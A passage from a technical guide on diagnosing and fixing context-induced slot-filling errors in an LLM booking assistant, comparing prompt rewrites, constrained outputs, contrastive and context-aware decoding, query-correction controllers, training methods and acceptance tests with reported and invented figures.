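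Recovery is also unstable when the loss is small. In Niu and colleagues' data on national languages, the added sentence lowered the margin by only about 0.3 and switching off the heads raised it by 2.75, which gives a recovery of about 9. Zheng and Shi limit this problem by requiring a loss of at least 0.5, but small losses still have a large effect on an average of ratios. Dividing their average rise by their average loss gives 1.27, whereas averaging the ratios gives 1.464.

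Setting a head's output to zero can also put the network into unfamiliar states, which can greatly exaggerate how much the head matters. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead replaced each part's output with the constant that did the least harm. For the typical part, this did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small.

On 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi left the shared heads on but replaced their outputs at the answer position with those from the same query without the mention. This recovered 60.4% of the margin loss, compared with 6.5% for rarely chosen heads. It is probably a better estimate than ablation gives of what the shared heads contribute at the answer position, because the model normally produces the replacement outputs. It may underestimate their total contribution, because the replacement acts only at the last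 position, while the ablation acts at every position.

A booking assistant also needs to copy words from the context. When a user asks for business class, heads that make such words more likely help the assistant enter the right value. In Zheng and Shi's closest test of this kind of copying, the model had to apply made-up mappings given in the prompt. With the shared heads turned off, its first choice was right as often as before, but the share of right answers that appeared in its top ten fell from 66.9% to 61.0%. The drop was largest for mappings to nonsense labels.

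## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Few people who run a booking assistant can switch off its attention heads, and most errors don't require it. Simpler remedies change the text the model reads, the answers it can give, or the form it has filled in. Which one to try first depends on where the earlier tests located the fault.

| What the tests showed | First remedy to try | Main risk |
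|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong even in a fresh session | Define the term in the prompt, or let ordinary code do the mapping | Later text in the chat may undo the definition |
| A passing mention changes the answer | Remove or rewrite the mention | The request may depend on it |
| An old value comes back after a change | Put the current values in one new message | The list may contain the same error |
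| A run of similar answers carries over | Start a fresh session | Useful history disappears |
| The model can supply the value but leaves the field out | Correct the form afterwards | The correction may break forms that were right |
| A stated detail outweighs an unstated requirement | Have the model state the goal first | It may apply requirements that don't exist |

### Changing the text the model reads

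The simplest remedy for the booking error is to leave the remark about the sister out of the text the model receives when it fills in the form. The basic test has already shown how this affects the error. Deciding what to leave out is hard without knowing the right answer. Dokme and Heck could hide superseded values because annotations in their data marked them. An assistant in real use has no such annotations, so it needs a rule, such as sending the model only the latest request. Any such rule will sometimes remove something that matters. For example, a request for "the same cabin as my sister" makes no sense without the remark.

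Software can also rewrite the remark as "My sister disliked the food on her flight last month", which keeps the complaint and drops the cabin class. This suits an assistant that has to record complaints as well as book seats, though a request for the sister's cabin would still fail.

When values have changed, the usual advice is to restate the current ones just before the query. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. Llama-3.1-8B solved 78.2% of mathematics problems when one message contained all the information, and 44.3% when a simulated user gave it out over several messages. On programming tasks, the figures were 32.0% and 22.3%. The single-message version didn't include the earlier conversation, so the result supports replacing the history with a summary more than adding a summary to it. In Varshney and Yadav's test,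 an accurate list of the current rules didn't reduce the original Llama's use of withdrawn rules when the conversation remained in the context.

If the model writes the summary, "business" can outscore "economy" there just as it did in the form. Dokme and Heck had five models list all the current values before each database query, and ordinary code then built the query from the list. The share of exactly correct queries rose only from .318 to .353. Listing the values fixed 21% of the queries that the models had been getting wrong, but it broke about half of those they had been getting right. Listing values first is therefore a risky default. It makes more sense as a check, with the assistant asking the user when the list and the form disagree.

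### Asking the model to reason first

The car-wash question has produced the most detailed results on prompting. Jo tested a STAR prompt, which tells the model to write out the situation, task, action and result in that order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly chose to drive in 17 of 20 runs with this prompt and in none without it. Facts about the user alone, including that her car was parked in the driveway, led to only 6 correct answers in 20. Combining the facts with the STAR prompt led to 19.

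The task step seems to matter most. The model described the task as mainly about the car in all 17 correct runs and as mainly about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, that requirement is in the context and can influence the choice. Before filling in the cabin field, a booking assistant could similarly write down whose seat it is booking and what that person asked for.

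The same four steps largely failed inside a real product. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 100 of 100 runs with the short prompt. When the steps were part of an interview-coaching program's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The long prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which Jo thinks made it give a conclusion before reasoning. In one manual test, it began with "Walk", went through the four steps, worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

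That explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test the long prompt without those instructions. The prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, and either could have contributed. Both studies used one question and one family of models. Still, a drop from 100% to 30% or less justifies testing any prompt inside the full set of instructions it will run with. If the assistant fills in a form from top to bottom, the reasoning field also has to come before the cabin field, because reasoning written afterwards can't affect the choice.

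Prompts like these may also just make a model more cautious. Li and colleagues checked for this with their 100 pairs of scenarios, in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. They tested four models with three prompts, which asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions the goal depends on, or break the goal into steps. Selectivity clearly improved in only one of the 12 combinations, DeepSeek R1 with the third prompt, where it rose by .041. Half of the estimated changes were negative.

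A fourth prompt told the models to imagine that the most noticeable resource in the question was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from .84 to about .53 because the model applied requirements that weren't there. Its answers hardly changed on questions where the requirement did apply, so a test with only those questions would not have revealed this problem.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports much more harm from the same kinds of prompt. Across ten models, accuracy on questions with a requirement rose by only .01 to .04 on average. It rose by .44 to .47 relative to accuracy on questions without one, mostly because accuracy on those questions fell. Both papers found little benefit, but the larger estimate of harm needs caution. Its scenarios came from an older benchmark, and when Li and colleagues audited 100 of that benchmark's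 pairs, only 4 were close enough in wording to isolate the requirement.

Stating the requirement outright helped models that often missed it. In one scenario, Li and colleagues added that a couch was far too heavy to carry. Clauses of this kind raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than irrelevant clauses of the same length did. For seven of the ten models, the advantage was 7 points or less. But the person writing the prompt has to know the requirement already.

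### Limiting the output to permitted values

Many systems can block every output except those on a list. This prevents answers such as "window" or "Friday" in the cabin field, but it can't fix the booking error, because business is a permitted cabin class. Blocking the other words rescales the probabilities of those that remain:

new p(v) = p(v) / (total probability of the permitted values)

The same total divides both "economy" and "business", so their ratio stays the same. With the remark in place, their logits were 5.8 and 6.5, so the margin is −0.7 with or without the list.

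Blocking can even favor a wrong answer when synonyms split the right answer's probability, as in the earlier example, because the software discards the probability of "coach" and "standard". Showing the model the list as well is better, because the model can then move that probability to the accepted word.

A list of allowed values does help when the unwanted value isn't on it. Dokme and Heck took five models' queries and removed every field that the database didn't allow or that had an invalid value. The share of exactly correct queries rose from .318 to .445 on average, and from .165 to .449 for Mistral 7B, which often wrote invalid values. In the booking chat, the same check would catch "first" if the plane had no first-class cabin.

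Changing the form may help more than a stricter list. If the field accepts "cheapest available", the model can copy the user's word, and ordinary code can look up the fares and pick the seat. The model no longer has to map that word to a seat, and its tendency to repeat words from the context now makes the right answer more likely. The new value needs the same tests as any other remedy.

### Subtracting the pull of the history

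*Contrastive scoring* runs the model twice and subtracts some of one run's scores from the other's. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives a general formula that covers many versions:

score(v) = a × log p₊(v) − b × log p₋(v)

Here p₊ comes from the run the designer prefers, p₋ comes from a reference run, and a and b are weights. The choice of reference determines what the subtraction removes. To remove the pull of the sister's remark, the reference has to contain the remark but not the request for the cheapest seat:

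score(v) = z(v | full conversation) − w × z(v | history alone)

Logits can replace log-probabilities here because, within each run, the two differ by the same amount for every value. The table adds invented reference logits to the booking example and uses a weight w of 0.5.

| | Economy | Business | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.8 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| History alone | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
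| Corrected score | 4.8 | 4.25 | 1.1 |

With the history alone, "business" leads by 2.5. Subtracting half of that lead raises the margin from −0.7 to 0.55, so the assistant enters "economy".

Now suppose another user has the same history but does want business class. With the full conversation, the logits are 5.0 for "business" and 4.2 for "economy", so the uncorrected answer is right. The correction lowers them to 2.75 and 3.2, so the assistant books economy. The correction doesn't distinguish between history that misleads the model and history that helps it.

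A smaller weight doesn't solve this. The first user gets the right seat only if w is above 0.28 (0.7 / 2.5), and the second only if w is below 0.32 (0.8 / 2.5). That range is narrow, and other requests would need different weights.

With w set to 1, the method amounts to dividing each value's probability by its probability in the reference run. Zhao and colleagues used a similar calibration against majority-label and recency bias, with a meaningless input such as "N/A" as the reference. Huang warns of another risk: a word with a tiny reference probability can win even if it is implausible in the full conversation. For example, a value with a logit of 1.0 in the full conversation and −8 in the reference would score 5.0 and beat "economy". The software should therefore apply the correction only to values that score reasonably well in the full conversation.

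### Why context-aware decoding can make the error worse

The best-known contrastive method, *context-aware decoding*, has the opposite purpose. It makes a model rely more on a document it has received and less on what it learned in training. Its reference run therefore leaves the context out:

score(v) = (1 + α) × z(v | context and query) − α × z(v | query)

Without the remark, "economy" had a logit of 6.0 and "business" 3.0. With α = 0.5, the method changes the scores to 5.7 for "economy" and 8.25 for "business", so the margin falls from −0.7 to −2.55. In general, the method lowers the margin by α times the margin loss, so it does more damage when the mention has already lowered the margin more. Huang gives a similar example with a wrong date in a document. The document may raise the date's score more than any other word's, and the method then raises it further.

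*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) shows both sides of this in an experiment that used the model's own written reasoning as the context. The reference run contained the question without the reasoning, and α was 1. The table gives Qwen3-8B's percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reasoning before the answer | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
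|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| Correct reasoning from the dataset | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| Reasoning for a different problem | 43.4 | 27.8 |

The last row is closest to the booking error because the added text has nothing to do with the question. Context-aware decoding lowered accuracy in that row by more than 15 points. Some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable refusals, since in one published example the model replied that the reasoning was unrelated to the question. Yamaguchi counts the drop as a success because the aim was to make answers depend more on the reasoning.

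With the model's own reasoning, accuracy also rose on four other sets of questions, by about 2 points on three of them and by 10 on a set of harder mathematics problems. Yamaguchi then checked the reasoning for all 1,319 GSM8K problems by hand. When the reasoning was correct, the method corrected 10 of 33 wrong answers and made none of the 1,168 right answers wrong. It corrected none of the 110 wrong answers that came with incorrect reasoning.

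This suggests a safer use in the booking chat. If the assistant correctly writes that the user wants economy but then enters "business", the software can contrast runs with and without that reasoning. Both runs include the remark about the sister, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the remark's influence, though this helps only if the reasoning is right.

Newer methods try to decide when to trust the context. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) distinguishes cases where the context corrects the model, cases where the model should resist it, and cases where the two agree. It describes existing methods with one formula:

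q(v) ∝ p(v | query)^(1−τ) × p(v | context and query)^τ

Ordinary decoding has τ = 1, context-aware decoding has τ above 1, and τ = 0 ignores the context. In the booking example, the margin is 3.0 − 3.7τ, so "economy" wins whenever τ is below about 0.81. The software would still have to detect that it should resist the context here. A fixed setting can't do that, and *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that a fixed-strength method got significantly worse as the documents it received became less relevant.

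*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses a gate that can return to the answer the model gives without the context. It targets cases where uninformative text has led the model to replace a correct answer, which is close to what happens in the booking chat. The paper reports that such methods mostly choose between the answer with the context and the answer without it, and rarely need to mix the two. For a booking assistant, that choice resembles starting a fresh session for only some requests. A fresh session works only when the request makes sense on its own.

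All these methods need scores for the possible answers, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Correcting the query afterwards

Dokme and Heck's *State–Action Controller* lets the model write its database query and then edits it. A linear readout of the model's internal state estimates the probability that the user has constrained each slot, such as price or area. The controller then follows these rules:

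1. If a slot is missing from the query and its probability is above .70, propose adding it. If a slot is present and its probability is below .50, propose deleting it. Otherwise, keep the model's decision about whether to include it.
2. Cancel a deletion if the user's latest explicit statement about the slot still supports a constraint.
3. Give an added slot the latest value that the user explicitly stated. If there isn't one, don't add the slot.
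4. Replace an existing value only if the user later stated a different one in a sentence that signals a change.
5. Reject any value the database doesn't allow. If the edited query no longer reads correctly as a query, use the original.

The controller takes values from the user's words because the readout is good at finding which slots matter but poor at finding their current values. The next table gives averages over five models, each tested on 1,000 simulated tasks. The last two columns show the share of correct drafts that stayed correct and the share of wrong drafts that became correct.

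| Method | Exact queries | Tasks completed | Right drafts kept | Wrong drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | .318 | .272 | 1.000 | .000 |
| Model lists all values first | .353 | .328 | .503 | .209 |
| The same, with ten examples | .393 | .363 | .523 | .251 |
| Separately trained tracker | .549 | .372 | .654 | .402 |
| Controller | .621 | .371 | .965 | .401 |
| Query built from the true values | .983 | .423 | | |

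The controller nearly doubled the share of exact queries, from .318 to .621, and raised task success from .272 to .371. Even with nearly perfect queries, task success reached only .423, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. The tracker completed as many tasks as the controller but broke far more correct queries. The controller needs no extra run of the model and took 5 to 7 milliseconds per query in the two models timed.

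The gain depends on the readout. On the development tasks, Qwen 7B answered 70.8% of queries exactly with the real readout and 58.6% with readouts shuffled between conversations. On 911 dialogues written by people, the controller raised the share of queries answered exactly by 15.8 percentage points and made a correct answer wrong in about 1% of turns.

It worked much less well on errors like the one in the booking chat. When Dokme and Heck applied it to the omissions they had sorted into profiles, it repaired 83.3% of the deployment cases, where the model could supply the right value but had left the slot out. It repaired only 13.1% of the 198 binding cases, where a competing value was ahead of the right one. In 112 of the binding cases it found no usable value in the user's words, and in 60 it chose a value other than the right one. In the main test, only 355 of its 21,591 edits replaced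 a wrong value.

In the invented booking chat, the user never says "economy", so a controller that looks for explicit values would probably leave "business" in the form. If the cabin field were empty, the controller might add "business", because that is the only cabin class the user names, in the remark about the sister. A controller for bookings would need a rule that maps "cheapest" to economy and a way to tell whose flight a sentence is about.

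### Training the model

A developer who can change the model's parameters can train it to rely less on outdated parts of a conversation. In the experiment that compared one message with several, Chen and colleagues were developing such a method. They kept conversations in which a model did worse than it did with all the information in one message, and used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward was

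reward = correctness + α × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and pᵢ is the probability the original model gives the answer's i-th token when it reads the whole problem in one message. The second term favours answers the model would have given if the user had stated everything correctly from the start.

In their test most similar to a changed booking, the user corrected wrong conditions in mathematics problems one at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

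| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

The new method raised average accuracy by about 11 points, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for 10 of them. The added reward helped more when users only added information. In those cases, the new method raised average accuracy on mathematics by 19 points, compared with 13 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

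Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained models still used helpful information from earlier messages. On a task that required summarising long conversations, three models scored higher and the fourth scored nearly the same. Training slightly reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems given in one message, from 78.2% to 75.4%, but raised its accuracy from 44.3% to 65.4% when the problems were spread over several messages.

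*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) trains the model on pairs of actions instead. The model chooses one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the recent part, and training favours the second. This method assumes that older text does more harm than good. If the user said early on that her employer pays only for economy, training would favour the action chosen without that information.

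In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) adds a small network that gives each stored position in the text a score r between 0 and 1 for whether to keep it. The model then adds 5 × ln(r) to that position's attention score before softmax. A position with r = 0.01 receives −23, which almost removes it. The system found the latest value 99.5% of the time when a key had five values and 97.0% when it had ten. No comparison method exceeded 18%. But Xie tested the system only in a model with 793,000 parameters, about a ten-thousandth the size of the smaller Llama models discussed here. The method is also designed to suppress values that a later one has replaced, so it might not act on the sister's flight, which nothing in the chat replaces.

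### The acceptance check

A remedy should pass the matched test again on new requests, with the new instructions or software set up exactly as they will be for users. The old requests aren't suitable because the remedy's designers have already adjusted it to them. Dokme and Heck, for instance, chose their thresholds on one set of tasks and reported results on another.

The mentioned value needs to be right in some of the new requests, such as "Book me the same cabin as my sister". Otherwise, a remedy that always enters "economy" would look perfect. The next table shows invented results for 100 requests of each kind, before and after a correction such as contrastive scoring.

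| Request | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| No mention, economy is right | 97 | 96 |
| Irrelevant mention, economy is right | 70 | 92 |
| Relevant mention, business is right | 95 | 68 |

The correction gains 22 correct answers in the second row and loses 27 in the third. If the assistant enters only economy or business, we can combine these two rows using the selectivity measure from the car-wash experiments. Selectivity is the share of "economy" answers when economy is right, minus the share when business is right. It falls from .70 − .05 = .65 to .92 − .32 = .60, so the correction has made the assistant slightly less responsive to what the user wants.

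In each row, the tester should also count repaired and broken answers separately. A gain of 22 could mean 22 repaired and none broken, or 28 repaired and 6 broken. In the second case, the six conversations with broken answers are worth reading before anyone switches the remedy on.

Code can compare the completed forms with the right values, which is more reliable than having another model grade them. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions described the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in scenarios where the requirement didn't apply. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly.

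Whether a remedy is worth using also depends on how often the assistant is wrong to begin with. It increases the number of right answers only if

error rate × share of errors repaired > (1 − error rate) × share of right answers broken

Dokme and Heck's controller repaired 40.1% of wrong drafts and broke 3.5% of right ones. It repaired more drafts than it broke because the models wrote exact queries only about a third of the time. If the same rates applied to an assistant that fills in 98% of booking forms correctly, then in 1,000 bookings the controller would repair about 8 of the 20 wrong forms and break about 34 of the 980 right ones. At its most cautious setting, it repaired 26.8% of wrong drafts and broke 0.5% of right ones, so it would repair about five forms and break about five others.
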